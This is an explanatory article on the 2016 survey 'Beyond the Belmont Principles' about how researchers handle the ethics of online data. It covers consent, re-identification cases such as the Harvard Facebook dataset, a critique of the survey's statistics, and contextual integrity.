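# "Beyond the Belmont Principles": the 2016 survey of online data researchers by Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab

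## The Belmont principles and how the survey was done

*Beyond the Belmont Principles* is a 2016 paper by Jessica Vitak, Katie Shilton and Zahra Ashktorab of the University of Maryland. They surveyed 263 researchers who worked with online data, meaning posts, activity logs, network links and other records of people from internet services. The respondents mostly agreed on a few practices, such as deleting a person from a dataset on request, and disagreed on others, such as whether a researcher may deceive participants. The authors conclude that the three principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 US statement on the ethics of research with people, remain valid, but that the usual interpretations are not specific enough for online research.

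### The Belmont Report, the Common Rule and review boards

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched untreated syphilis progress in rural Black men in Alabama who believed they were getting free health care. In 1974, Congress passed the National Research Act, which created a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind research on people (Sedenberg and Hoffmann, 2016, *Recovering the History of Informed Consent for Data Science*). The act also required researchers with federal funding to submit their plans to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee at their institution that examines a study before it begins. The commission published its principles in 1979 as the Belmont Report, and in 1991 federal agencies adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule, that turns those principles into requirements. Vitak and colleagues credit the Common Rule with establishing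 IRBs, but the 1974 act already required them, and they were modeled on a committee that the National Institutes of Health set up in 1953.

The US Department of Health and Human Services keeps the full text online as *Read the Belmont Report*. Its first principle, respect for persons, asks researchers to treat people as capable of making their own decisions and to protect those whose capacity is limited. Researchers meet it mainly through informed consent, in which a person voluntarily agrees to take part after being told, and understanding, what the study involves. Beneficence means doing no harm, and maximizing a study's possible benefits while minimizing its possible harms, which requires researchers to assess both systematically. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it, so it applies to how researchers select subjects. The commission gave the example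 of 19th-century research, in which poor ward patients served as subjects while the improved care went mostly to private patients.

The commission offered these principles as a framework for working through difficult questions and did not expect them to settle every case. In a footnote, it declined to set any policy on social experimentation and left that to a successor body.

The Common Rule applies only to research on "human subjects", and its definition leaves out a good deal of online research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics*, a living person is a human subject if the researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or obtains private information that readily reveals who they are. Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording.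 It is also private if someone supplied it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record.

A researcher who downloads a year of public tweets about an election does not interact with anyone. The tweets are not private, because anyone can read them, so it doesn't matter that the usernames identify the writers. On the usual reading of the definition, she has no human subjects, needs no consent and may never deal with a review board. If she sends the same people a question, she has interacted with them, and they count as human subjects. Much therefore depends on what privacy people can reasonably expect on a website, which was at issue in the older of the two disputes described at the start of the survey paper.

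### Two disputes over Facebook

In March 2006 a team of sociologists from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles downloaded the Facebook profiles of a college's first-year class. Of the 1,640 students, 97.4 percent had a profile. The team planned to repeat the download each year until 2009 and added housing records to compare who lived together with who was friends online. The privacy scholar Michael Zimmer (2010) notes in *But the data is already public* that the college, its review board and Facebook had all given permission. Nobody told the students, and Jason Kaufman, who led the project, explained to Parry (2011), in *Harvard's Privacy Meltdown*, that alerting them risked "frightening people unnecessarily".

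The National Science Foundation, which helped to fund the work, required data sharing, and on 25 September 2008 the team released the first year of profiles as "Tastes, Ties, and Time". The team had removed names and student numbers and held back the lists of favourite books, films and music, which could identify a student. Other researchers had to apply for access and promise not to identify anyone, but anybody could download the codebook, which describes the variables. Zimmer identified the college as Harvard without opening the data. He learned from the codebook the size of the class and that the college was private and coeducational. A public remark placed it in New England, which left seven candidates. The codebook also listed majors that only Harvard offered, and Kaufman had described a housing system that matched Harvard's in a recorded talk. By 8 October the team had stopped approving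 requests for the dataset, and the dataset was still offline in 2011.

Vitak and colleagues write that within days outside researchers had re-identified the university "and some individuals". Zimmer's own account is narrower. He identified the college but did not try to identify any student, and he states that nobody in the dataset had been positively identified. He did think that knowing the college made this much easier, perhaps trivial. Parry's article, published in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* three years after the release, supports this. The codebook listed three students from Utah, and a *Chronicle* reporter quickly traced one of them through a Facebook group for the class. The case is good evidence that removing names does not prevent re-identification, but the only student exposed was a presumed member of the dataset, whom a journalist traced years later.

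The team's defence was that the profiles were already visible. *Research Ethics in the Big Data Era* (Zimmer, 2015) quotes the researchers comparing their work to "sitting in a public square" and taking notes on what people did. But the assistants who downloaded the profiles were apparently Harvard students, and a Facebook user could show a profile to the college network while hiding it from everyone else, so some of what the assistants saw may never have been public. The former student from Utah made much the same objection to the reporter. She was not worried about her own profile, but she thought the team should have told the class, given the access its assistants may have had.

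The second dispute concerned a 2014 study in which researchers from Facebook and academia tested whether emotions spread through social networks. They changed how much positive or negative content appeared in users' feeds and measured the emotional tone of what those users then wrote. Critics objected that the users had not given informed consent and that the study might have put them at risk. The argument that the data were public does not apply here, because the Common Rule counts manipulating a person's environment for research as an intervention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people asked whether users had consented by accepting Facebook's Terms of Service, whether the researchers owed them an explanation afterwards, how thoroughly a university board had reviewed the study, and whether companies should review their own research. The last question arises because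 the Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or support, so a company's experiments on its own users can fall outside it.

### Twenty interviews

Before the survey, Shilton and a colleague, Sheridan Sayles, held 20 semi-structured interviews with researchers about how they handled problems of this kind. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer works from a list of topics but can follow up on the answers. The interviewees were academics in the US and Europe, and researchers in consulting or industrial laboratories, with doctorates in fields from computer science to communication and business. All used open online datasets, according to *Changing Practices in Big Data Research Ethics* (Shilton, 2019).

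Many of the difficulties researchers described were familiar ones about consent, risk and platform restrictions, but some had hardly appeared in the literature. Shilton's *Emerging Ethics Norms in Social Media Research* mentions the fear of looking like a spammer and unease about judging the people one studies. She also found a pervasive feeling that academics should not have to hold back, since companies and governments were using the same data anyway.

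None of the 20 interviewees reported that a review board had challenged them on ethics. The challenges came from peers, reviewers of their papers, funding agencies and colleagues on interdisciplinary teams. Twenty interviews cannot establish how common this is. Boards may have looked at the studies and found nothing wrong, but it seems likelier, given the definition of a human subject, that many never had reason to look closely at work on open datasets. Shilton sees peer review as a poor replacement for board review because reviewers usually see a study only after it is finished, when it is too late to prevent harm.

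The survey also tested ideas from the interviews. Several interviewees attributed ethical disagreements to discipline. One thought a lot of computer scientists "see no problem with scraping public data anywhere" (scraping is the automated copying of web pages). Another contrasted academics under "really extreme" review boards with companies that had none. Vitak and colleagues describe such remarks as sometimes close to accusations. To test them, they recorded each respondent's degree and type of workplace.

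### The questionnaire and the sample

The survey items came from the interviews, guidance from the authors' own review board, and the guidelines of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), which favour case-by-case deliberation over fixed rules. Respondents first reported how often they used each of 14 data sources and 11 collection methods. They then rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some statements began "I think it's permissible for researchers to", followed by an action such as scraping online forums. Others began "I think researchers should", followed by a practice such as sharing results with the people studied. A further set compared the ethical standards of academic and industry researchers. The main text gives figures for only some of the statements, and the full response frequencies are in an appendix.

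Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab derived a single score, the codified ethics measure, from 35 of the items. They used exploratory factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, and kept nine items. These include asking a review board for advice and telling people why one is collecting their data. The nine items are acceptably consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.71. Alpha approaches 1 as the answers to a set of items move more closely together. A high score means that a respondent endorses the kind of practices that review boards and the AoIR guidelines recommend, but the score does not measure whether they follow those practices.

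In response to an open question, 162 respondents described their personal code of ethics for online data, half of them in fewer than 24 words. Each author independently drafted a set of codes, and after three rounds of comparison they settled on 11 themes, including public data, informed consent and "do no harm". Two authors then coded every answer, allowing several themes per answer, and agreed on 97 percent of the codes before discussing the rest. That figure slightly overstates how reliable the coding was, because a short answer touches few of the 11 themes and two coders will often agree by chance that a theme is absent. The paper gives no statistic that corrects for this.

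To find respondents, Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab searched the papers published since 2011 at seven conferences, including CHI (human-computer interaction) and KDD (data mining), for terms such as "twitter", "big data" and "text mining". For an eighth conference, ICWSM (social media), they contacted the programme committees of the previous two meetings. This produced about 2,800 names. They emailed each person a link and one reminder during the four weeks in April and May 2015 when the survey was open. They also shared the link through social media and the mailing lists of scholarly associations.

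Of the 263 respondents, 74 percent worked at research universities and 13 percent in industry. Some 62 percent were from the United States, and 38 percent had degrees in computer science or engineering. The survey compared 100 computer scientists, 70 social scientists and 62 information scientists, enough to detect sizeable differences between disciplines. The comparison between workplaces is weaker because it includes only 35 people in industry and 12 in government and non-profit organisations.

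Many of the respondents worked mainly with data other than scraped posts. Asked to choose up to three sources that mattered most in their research, 43 percent picked attitudinal data, more than any other source, and 25 percent picked tweets. Researchers usually learn about attitudes by asking people, which involves interaction and normally consent. The survey invitation, *Please help with study on your online data collection practices* (Vitak, 2015), included survey data as a form of online data, alongside server logs and text mining. Two respondents who gave the same answer to a general question about consent may therefore have had very different studies in mind.

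### What the sample can support

The exact response rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many people saw the link on a mailing list and the invitation asked readers to pass it on. Even if every respondent had come from the 2,800 emails, the rate would be 9.4 percent. A low rate matters less when the people who answer resemble those who don't, but there is reason to doubt that they did here. In a message posted on 10 May, Vitak told readers that the study was about ethics, called this an important topic for their community and asked for 15 minutes of their time. Researchers who cared about the subject were surely more likely to respond. Vitak and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that the written answers show a range of experience, quoting one person who had thought about a personal code "but probably not enough". The answers are fair evidence of variety, but they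 can't correct for having too many respondents who care about ethics.

Respondents may also have described themselves as more careful than they are. The authors kept the survey anonymous, reminded people of this throughout and tried to word the questions neutrally, which reduces the pressure to give a flattering answer but does not remove it. The argument over the Facebook experiment, then less than a year old, probably added to that pressure. Self-selection and self-flattery both inflate support for cautious practices, so the percentages endorsing those practices are best read as high estimates for the field. The evidence of disagreement is more reliable, because a split among the 263 respondents shows that researchers in the field disagree, even if the split is a different size among the thousands who did not answer.

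Another weakness is that the statements mostly left out context. Respondents rating whether it is permissible to "collect sensitive information from online sources" were not told whose information it was, which site it came from or what the study was for. Some complained about this, and the authors agreed. An answer in the middle of the scale could mean that respondents were indifferent or that their answer depended on the case. For later work, Vitak and colleagues suggest studying narrower groups of researchers and using methods such as the factorial survey, which presents short scenarios and systematically varies their details to measure how much each detail shifts people's judgement.

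## What researchers said about consent, data sharing and harm

### Consent and public data

Only 22 percent of respondents agreed that researchers always need informed consent to collect online data. Support was higher when Vitak and colleagues named a specific kind of data: 65 percent thought consent was necessary for "potentially sensitive information", 52 percent for "personal information" and 44 percent for data from minors. The figure for minors is oddly low, since children usually get more protection in research than adults. Some respondents may have reasoned that only a parent can consent for a child, or that researchers often can't tell a user's age, a difficulty Shilton mentions in her essay on the survey.

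In practice, 35.6 percent of respondents said they had never used online data without consent, and 34.8 percent said they did so often or very often. Vitak and colleagues write that behaviour mirrored beliefs, but these are totals for the whole sample, and they don't show whether the respondents who thought consent necessary were the ones who obtained it. More respondents always had consent than thought it always necessary. Those who had it without thinking it always necessary probably include many who worked with survey data.

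In the written answers, respondents' views depended heavily on what they counted as public. One information scientist accepted any data available "without logging in". Another researcher accepted data that people had volunteered "without any expectation of privacy", as on Twitter, but only for aggregate analysis. A professor of human-computer interaction relied on several review boards that had judged tweets to be in the public domain. A computer science professor considered whether the research departed significantly from the context in which people had first published, and so generally avoided scraping public sources.

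The same website can count as public by one of these tests and not by another. Suppose anyone can read a forum for people with depression, but its members believe that only other people with depression read it. The forum is public by the login test but not by the test of expected privacy. The computer science professor would probably not use it, because the members were writing for one another. Two researchers can therefore agree that public data need no consent and still disagree about using this forum.

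Almost everyone who cited the public nature of online data also tried to anonymize it or avoid identifying people. Vitak and colleagues found that respondents often balanced one protection against another, using public data without consent but removing identities. Some respondents did not see anonymity as the right protection. One information scientist wanted to let community members put their names to their quotations if they wished, and a human-computer interaction researcher obtained consent by looking through the content with its owner.

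Respondents endorsed openness more often than they practised it. About 66 percent thought researchers should tell people why they are collecting their data, and 69.2 percent thought they should share results with the people studied, but only 30.5 percent shared results often or very often. Another 33.6 percent had done so a few times. While 73.3 percent thought researchers should ask a review board or internal reviewers for advice on ethics, 58.2 percent had discussed ethics with one. Some of those who had not may have had no board to ask.

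### Sharing data and code

Half of the respondents had made datasets available, either to other academics under restrictions or to the public. Others withheld data because they feared participants could be re-identified. One professor of information science never shared raw datasets, did not discuss unique participants, and checked his results for privacy breaches before reporting them. Some researchers released data only for "research and development", and some asked applicants for names and titles to confirm that they were researchers.

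Vetting applicants relies on other researchers to handle the data responsibly, and it protects only what they have to request. It did not protect the Harvard dataset's codebook, which anyone could download.

Quotations carry a similar risk, because anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find who wrote it. One information scientist therefore wanted researchers to either get the writer's permission or alter the wording to reduce its "googleability". Altering a quotation protects the writer but weakens the evidence somewhat, since readers no longer see exactly what the person wrote.

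Fewer respondents, 29 percent, had shared the code they used to collect data. One respondent released programs that used a website's official interface but withheld scrapers that violated the site's Terms of Service.

### Harm and the Golden Rule

A majority of respondents (56.9 percent) agreed that researchers should collect online data only when the benefits outweigh the potential harms. That support might seem low for a rule so close to the Belmont Report's principle of beneficence, but those who disagreed were not necessarily indifferent to harm. A researcher might reject the rule because they think counting public tweets hurts nobody, so there is nothing to weigh, or because they think a benefit to society cannot justify harming a person who never agreed to take part.

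Several respondents gave their personal code of ethics as "Do no harm" and wrote little or nothing else. Some promised never to hurt participants in any way, and others promised to keep the risk minimal. A sociologist working in industry wrote "Do no intentional harm", which allows for harm that a researcher fails to foresee. Vitak and colleagues noticed that few respondents allowed for this and that most seemed to trust their own judgement of what might be harmful.

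The same trust underlies the Golden Rule, which respondents cited by name or paraphrased. One information scientist asked, "would I participate in this study?" This quick check will catch some bad studies, but the answer depends on the researcher's own circumstances. A tenured professor may not mind a stranger analysing her old posts, while someone who has written about debt or illness under a thinly disguised name has more to lose.

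Other respondents deferred to the Belmont Report, the Common Rule or their review board, and one reported having no personal code beyond these. A few gave brief answers, such as "Flexible", "Under construction" and "It is ok to break the rules", which Shilton quotes in slides from a later talk.

### Where respondents agreed and disagreed

To find common ground, Vitak and colleagues sorted 30 statements by the mean and variance of their scores on a five-point scale. They counted a mean above 3.5 as agreement and one below 3 as disagreement. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how far the answers spread around the mean. They called a variance below 0.8 low and one above 1.2 high, and left out statements that fell between the cut-offs.

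| | Low variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | Remove people from datasets on request; ask colleagues about research ethics; ask review boards; share results with participants; think about outliers | Using non-representative samples is permissible; remove unique individuals before sharing data; researchers can't collect large-scale data if they must get consent |
| **Disagreement** | None | Ignore Terms of Service when necessary; deceive participants; share raw data with key stakeholders; researchers can get informed consent in large-scale studies |

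Removing people on request had the most support, at 91.5 percent, followed by thinking about outliers (people whose data stand out from the rest) at 88.6 percent and asking colleagues at 87.1 percent. Vitak and colleagues describe the outlier item as being careful about what one reports or shares, but respondents rated a statement about thinking of outliers "when designing studies", which a researcher could do for purely statistical reasons.

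The printed figures don't quite match the table. Asking review boards has a variance of 0.81 (standard deviation 0.90), just too high for the low-variance group. Respondents rated scraping online forums as permissible, with a mean of 3.98. Its variance of 0.79 (standard deviation 0.89) seems to qualify, but the table omits it. The margins are tiny, but the omission matters because all five practices on the agreed list are precautions, while respondents agreed about as firmly that they may scrape forums.

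Respondents were clearly divided on whether researchers may collect sensitive information (mean 3.05, variance about 1.35). This item is not in the table because a mean between 3 and 3.5 counts as neither agreement nor disagreement under the cut-offs.

Vitak and colleagues infer from the empty cell that there was no statement "with which a majority of participants disagreed". That doesn't follow, because a statement most people reject can still have high variance. If 70 percent strongly disagree and 30 percent agree, the variance is 1.89, which puts the statement in the high-variance column. This very likely happened with the item on Terms of Service, which had a mean of 2.19 and a standard deviation of 1.21. If a majority didn't disagree with it, at least 44 percent of respondents must have chosen "strongly disagree" and no more than about 5 percent "disagree", which would be a strange pattern.

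It is less clear what the majority rejected, because the paper words the item in two ways. In the text, the item begins "I think researchers should" and goes on to describe ignoring a website's Terms of Service when necessary to collect data. In the table, it begins "It's permissible for researchers to", and Shilton's slides repeat that wording. A person may think that researchers are free to break a website's terms for a good reason without thinking that they ought to, so if respondents saw the "should" version, the low score overstates how many consider the practice wrong. Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab disagreed among themselves about the practice, and Zimmer, Fiesler and Vitak (2026) returned to the question ten years later in *Research Ethics*.

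Respondents also differed over deception, with a mean response of 2.61 and a standard deviation of 1.23. The paper's example of a mild case is a study that asked travellers about airport waiting times from a Twitter account called @TSAtracker, without revealing that the people asking were researchers. Asked separately when deception is acceptable, 21 percent of respondents said never, and most of the others required consent, minimal risk or both. A study can involve both consent and deception if people agree to take part without knowing its full purpose and the researcher explains it afterwards, as one respondent reported doing.

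Two of the disputed statements are about whether large studies can get consent. Respondents leaned towards agreeing that a consent requirement would rule out large-scale collection, and towards disagreeing that consent is possible on that scale. The disagreement among respondents is partly practical. Someone who surveys 10,000 people can ask each of them for consent, while someone who downloads ten million tweets can't, though both may hold the same view of what researchers owe to people they can ask.

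### Do field and workplace explain the disagreement?

Vitak and colleagues conclude that their data "disprove narratives of difference" between disciplines and between academia and industry, the two explanations interviewees had offered. Their results support the weaker claim that most of the variation lies within these groups.

Among the disputed statements, Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab report that only the one on deception differed significantly by discipline. Computer and information scientists approved of deception less than communication scholars did, though not less than all social scientists. The three suggest that communication researchers study deception as a normal topic and find the word less alarming. But a few sentences later they report that computer scientists were also significantly more negative about removing unique individuals before sharing data, apparently because deleting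 cases damages the dataset. One respondent had compromised by merging unique cases into larger categories.

The main test used the codified ethics measure, which averages nine items. These are the five agreed practices plus notifying people, weighing benefits against harms, thinking about ethics when designing a project, and holding researchers to a higher standard than others who use online data. Respondents averaged 4.00 (SD 0.49), so most clustered towards the cautious end.

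The nine-item measure includes none of the seven disputed statements in the table. Comparing scores on it can therefore show whether some groups endorse the common precautions more strongly than others, but not whether field or workplace explains the disagreement over Terms of Service, deception or the feasibility of consent.

Vitak and colleagues ran a regression to estimate how sex, field of degree, workplace, level of education and living in the United States each related to the score, holding the others constant. Together these characteristics explained only about 2 percent of the variation in scores (adjusted R² = 0.02). The overall p-value was 0.15, meaning that if none of the characteristics mattered, chance alone would produce a fit at least this good 15 percent of the time.

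One characteristic, working in industry, was significant on its own and was associated with a lower score (p = 0.02). This is weak evidence by itself, because the regression tested seven coefficients and one could easily fall below 0.05 by chance. The comparison is also awkward because the regression set industry against the 12 people in government and non-profit organisations, and never directly against academia.

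In another exception, respondents scored lower the more often they collected data through third-party applications, but those who used such applications at all did not score significantly differently from those who didn't.

### The gap between industry and academia

The average scores allow a rough check of the comparison that the interviewees had in mind. The 35 people in industry averaged 3.75 and the 207 academics 4.02. The gap of 0.27 points is about 0.55 standard deviations, which most social scientists would call moderate. If both groups have the overall standard deviation of 0.49, the standard error of the gap, meaning the typical size of the error that comes from sampling, is:

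0.49 × √(1/35 + 1/207) ≈ 0.09

Dividing 0.27 by 0.09 gives a t-statistic of about 3. If there were no real difference, a value at least this far from zero would occur about three times in a thousand. The calculation uses rounded figures and assumes that everyone in both groups answered all nine items, so the exact value could differ somewhat. It also doesn't adjust for the other characteristics in the regression.

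Vitak and colleagues nevertheless found no significant difference between academics and industry researchers. They ran their analysis in SPSS, a statistics program, using Tukey's b, a test that compares several groups at once. Its threshold is the average of the thresholds of two other tests, according to IBM's *One-Way ANOVA Post Hoc Tests*. When groups differ in size, most tests of this type use the harmonic mean of the sizes, according to the SPSS help page *POSTHOC Subcommand*. Small groups pull this average down sharply, and for groups of 207, 35 and 12 it is about 26.

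The test therefore probably treated the 207 academics as if there were 26 of them. The gap between industry and academia was 0.27 points, just short of the roughly 0.30 it would then need to be significant. The gap between industry and the government and non-profit group was 0.36 points, which would be significant. This matches the pattern that Vitak and colleagues report. The smallest group had only 12 people, which seems to have made it harder to detect a difference between the two larger groups.

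Tukey's b, the test used, has another weakness. *An Updated Recommendation for Multiple Comparisons* describes simulations in which only four of the 18 comparison procedures in SPSS adequately controlled false positives. Tukey's b is not one of those four, which were all designed for data that break the usual assumptions. The significant result for the 12 government and non-profit workers is therefore not very reliable either.

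Even a sound test with a non-significant result would not have disproved a difference. Such a result means the data would not be surprising if the groups were equal, but the same data may fit a sizeable gap just as well. In a small study, a large effect can be "drowned in noise" (*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles and estimated that 76 to 85 percent of psychology articles discussing a non-significant finding mistakenly treat it as showing no effect.

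To show that two groups are alike, researchers need a different procedure, such as the equivalence test that *Addressing Common Misuses and Pitfalls of P values in Biomedical Research* recommends. They decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The rough figures here give a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.45 points, so the gap could be nearly a full standard deviation.

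The low R² doesn't rule out a gap of 0.55 standard deviations between industry researchers and academics either. Industry researchers were a small part of the sample, so a gap that size would account for less than 4 percent of the variation in scores.

These results don't show that people in industry are less ethical. One of the nine items is about asking a review board or internal reviewers for advice, and a respondent whose company has neither might reasonably give it a low rating. Only 35 people from industry volunteered, so the difference may also reflect who chose to answer.

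### How the groups judged one another

Vitak and colleagues found small differences in the codified measure but clearer ones in how researchers saw each other. When asked whether academics consider the ethics of their data collection more than industry researchers do, academics averaged 3.69 and industry researchers 2.97, while social scientists averaged 3.94 and computer scientists 3.36. The authors suggest that computer scientists may be less critical of industry because more of them have worked there or collaborated with former students who work there.

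Differences in respondents' backgrounds explained between 4 and 10 percent of the variation in answers to three questions of this kind, more than they explained in the codified measure. Respondents broadly agreed that researchers face a higher ethical standard than others who use online data (mean 3.88). They agreed less strongly that researchers should face one (mean 3.46), which fits the resentment expressed in the interviews.

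Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab take the contrast between researchers' perceptions and their scores on the codified measure to mean that the perceived differences "are not reflected in practice", although the measure covers only attitudes. For academia and industry, this contrast is also smaller than it first appears. The two groups differed by about 0.65 standard deviations in their views of who considers ethics more, and by 0.55 in their scores on the measure. The contrast is clearer among disciplines. Social scientists and computer scientists differed by about half a standard deviation in their view of academics, but the regression found no significant effect of discipline on the measure.

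## The argument that the Belmont principles are not specific enough

Vitak and colleagues argue that the Common Rule and review boards have turned the three Belmont principles into a few standard requirements, which are hard to meet with online data. They propose basing new norms on precautions that researchers already agree on and that go beyond these requirements. In their conclusion, they write that the principles themselves "no longer provide sufficient guidance", but a few lines later they narrow this criticism to the usual interpretations of the principles.

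### The strain on each principle

Researchers usually show respect for persons by obtaining informed consent, but they can hardly get it from everyone who contributes to a huge public stream of posts. These people may not know that anyone is watching, and they often have no say in what the researcher collects. Privacy settings keep out strangers, but not necessarily researchers who work with the platform. Shilton points out that much of this data documents how people work, which a researcher might have needed consent to record elsewhere. A researcher has to ask before sitting in on a software team's meetings, but usually not before downloading the team's public forum.

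Under beneficence, boards usually try to limit harm by keeping participants anonymous, but that protection has often failed. In 2006 AOL released more than 20 million search queries from 658,000 users to help academics study search engines, and outsiders identified some of the users from their searches (Zimmer, 2018). The harm is also hard to estimate. Social media posts can reveal a person's mental health, and the same inference could help a clinic find people who need treatment or help an insurer turn them away. Shilton adds that anonymity does little for a community that a study names. If researchers report that a forum is hostile to newcomers, the attention may hurt its members even though the paper identifies none of them.

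The regulations make this worse by exempting research on existing public datasets, on the assumption that it carries minimal risk. Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where Are Human Subjects in Big Data Research?*, call this assumption a misconception, because researchers can combine public data with other datasets in ways that seriously endanger people. Paxton (2020), in *The Belmont Report in the Age of Big Data*, gives the example of Hauge and colleagues, who used only freely available data to try to identify the artist Banksy and uncovered a great deal about the person they singled out.

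"Beyond the Belmont Principles" makes a weaker case on justice, the Belmont principle that concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. The paper objects that social media users do not mirror the population, and cites a 2015 Facebook study of exposure to political content. The study covered only active users who had stated their political leaning, about 4 percent of Facebook's American users. That limits what it can tell us about everybody else, but it is unfair only if the people left out lose something as a result. The paper also objects that researchers allied with a platform get more data than others do. This is unfair to the other researchers, but it has little to do with the people studied.

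A better objection can be drawn from the commission's own text, which HHS, the US health department, keeps online. The commission warns against selecting classes of people "simply because of their easy availability". Public posts attract researchers largely because they are easy to get, so researchers may study people who discuss an illness on an open forum far more often than people who can afford to discuss it in private.

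The argument that the principles are not specific enough fits only some of these problems, mainly harm and identifiability, where a conscientious researcher can't look up how much risk of re-identification is too much. The consent requirement is already quite specific, and more detail would not help anyone obtain consent from ten million people. The definition of a human subject is also fairly specific, but it leaves out most work on public posts. Still, most of the researchers in Shilton's interviews said additional resources would be useful, and some asked for structured codes of conduct.

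### Three proposed additions

Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab group the practices in their codified ethics measure into four categories. They regard one category, weighing benefits against harms, as existing Belmont guidance and say the other three go beyond it.

| Proposed addition | What researchers should do | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency with participants | Tell people why they are collecting the data | 66% |
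| | Share results with the people studied | 69.2% |
| | Remove people from datasets on request | 91.5% |
| Deliberation | Ask colleagues about their ethics practices | 87.1% |
| | Ask a review board or internal reviewers for advice | 73.3% |
| Caution in sharing results | Think about outliers when designing studies | 88.6% |

"Beyond the Belmont Principles" defines transparency as telling people what a researcher is doing with their data, why, and how the researcher is getting it. Researchers can do this before they collect the data or afterwards. Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab concede that transparency is harder for large collections of tweets and for data that a platform analyses itself, and they leave better methods to future work.

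The three transparency practices depend on one another. People who don't know they are in a dataset can't ask to be removed from it. Yet unless missing answers distort the figures, at least a quarter of respondents endorsed removal on request without endorsing the notice most people would need in order to ask. Removal on request may be so popular partly because it makes little work for researchers when few people know to ask.

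Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab follow the AoIR guidelines on deliberation, which recommend consulting as many people and resources as possible. They want researchers to consult review boards as well as colleagues, who may find it hard to be frank about a friend's project. They say researchers should talk to their board before collecting any online data, even when the rules don't require it, and hope that boards will learn from these conversations too. Shilton would like boards to act more as consultants on a study's design, a model that some industrial laboratories were already exploring.

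Caution in sharing results has the least support of the three, despite the 88.6 percent for the outlier statement, because that statement was about designing studies. The disputed statement about removing unique individuals before sharing data would be a closer match. Shilton's essay also lists removing potentially identifiable outliers before sharing results as an emerging norm, but later lists the removal of unique individuals among the significant disagreements.

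Vitak and colleagues admit that their guidance does not define what counts as careful. They recommend that researchers consult outsiders on each case, and suggest that people who knew Facebook and the pitfalls of anonymization might have prevented the trouble with the Harvard dataset. That is plausible, since Zimmer quickly identified the college from the codebook, but the recommendation makes caution depend on deliberation and adds no standard of its own.

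### Respecting the norms of a setting

The authors also draw advice from the ethics literature rather than from respondents' agreement. Researchers should report who is in their samples and how the samples may be biased. They should consider how a study could harm or benefit the most vulnerable people in it, because asking whether they would take part themselves is only a starting point. Where it is not reasonable to require consent, they should still try to respect the norms of the setting in which people created the data, which differ between Twitter, Reddit and a forum for software developers.

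This last piece of advice comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting it came from. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not an employer. Describing such a movement means specifying whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what conditions it passes. Nissenbaum called the match between these details and the norms of the setting "contextual integrity".

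Members of the open forum for people with depression confide in one another partly because the others do the same. A researcher who copies their posts is a new kind of recipient and confides nothing in return. Under Nissenbaum's approach, this departure from the forum's norms counts against the study but does not rule it out. The researcher must then ask how the study affects people's freedom and fair treatment, and whether it serves the forum's purposes. A study that helps moderators recognise a crisis might pass, but releasing the posts publicly with usernames almost certainly would not.

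Zimmer applies the approach to a dataset of nearly 70,000 profiles from the dating site OkCupid. Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish graduate student, and his collaborators collected the profiles in 2014 and 2015 through an account they had created to gain access. The profiles included answers to questions about drug use, infidelity and sexual preferences. In 2016 the team published them with the usernames attached. When someone asked on Twitter whether he had anonymized the data, Kirkegaard replied, "No. Data is already public." Zimmer concludes that the release broke the norms of the site and brought no benefit to its users. This conclusion hardly depends on whether the data were public, because people who describe themselves to possible partners have not agreed to appear in a research archive.

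Contextual norms also explain why accepting a website's terms is a poor substitute for consent. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that even clearer privacy policies would fail because nobody can understand every relevant fact when signing up. She instead proposes limits on what websites may collect and who they may share it with, suited to each setting.

Critics doubt that the approach gives definite answers. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, cites the sociologist James Rule, who thinks that conscientious analysts could apply it to the same facts and disagree. Diamantis is concerned with courts, where he expects companies to exploit that uncertainty against individuals. The uncertainty is also a problem for Vitak and colleagues because they set out to remedy a lack of specificity. Two careful researchers could read the same depression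 forum and disagree about whether its members would object to being studied. The advice alone does not narrow that disagreement, though evidence about what members expect would.

Diamantis also cites Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that an analysis based on norms can miss the concerns of vulnerable groups. A site's prevailing norms may suit most of its users and still expose a few. "Beyond the Belmont Principles" answers part of this objection with its separate advice about vulnerable people, though it doesn't say what to do when the two pieces of advice conflict.

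### What the Belmont Report already contains

Much of what Vitak and colleagues call transparency is in the Belmont Report. The commission wrote that researchers should generally tell subjects about a study's procedures, purposes, risks and expected benefits, and let them ask questions and withdraw at any time. According to Sedenberg and Hoffmann, the right to withdraw was already in federal guidance from 1971. If a study has to withhold some information from its subjects, the commission also required an adequate plan for explaining it to them afterwards, when appropriate, and for giving them the results.

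Vitak and colleagues do extend these provisions. The commission required a plan for sharing results only when a study withheld information, while they recommend sharing more generally. Withdrawing from a study usually means no longer taking part, which makes little sense for someone whose old posts are in a dataset. Removing data on request adapts the idea to online research. But notifying people is less demanding for a researcher than obtaining their consent. Researchers who collect data without consent and post a notice fall short of the Belmont standard for most research, although a notice is better than none.

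Deliberation is partly new, because the commission gave review committees a central role in judging risk but did not ask researchers to consult their colleagues. The commission's view of harm was broader than that of much later practice. It listed psychological, physical, legal, social and economic harms, and recognised that research can affect families and special groups in society. Shilton's worry about damage to an online community therefore fits within the Belmont Report. The commission also wanted researchers to show that involving vulnerable people was appropriate.

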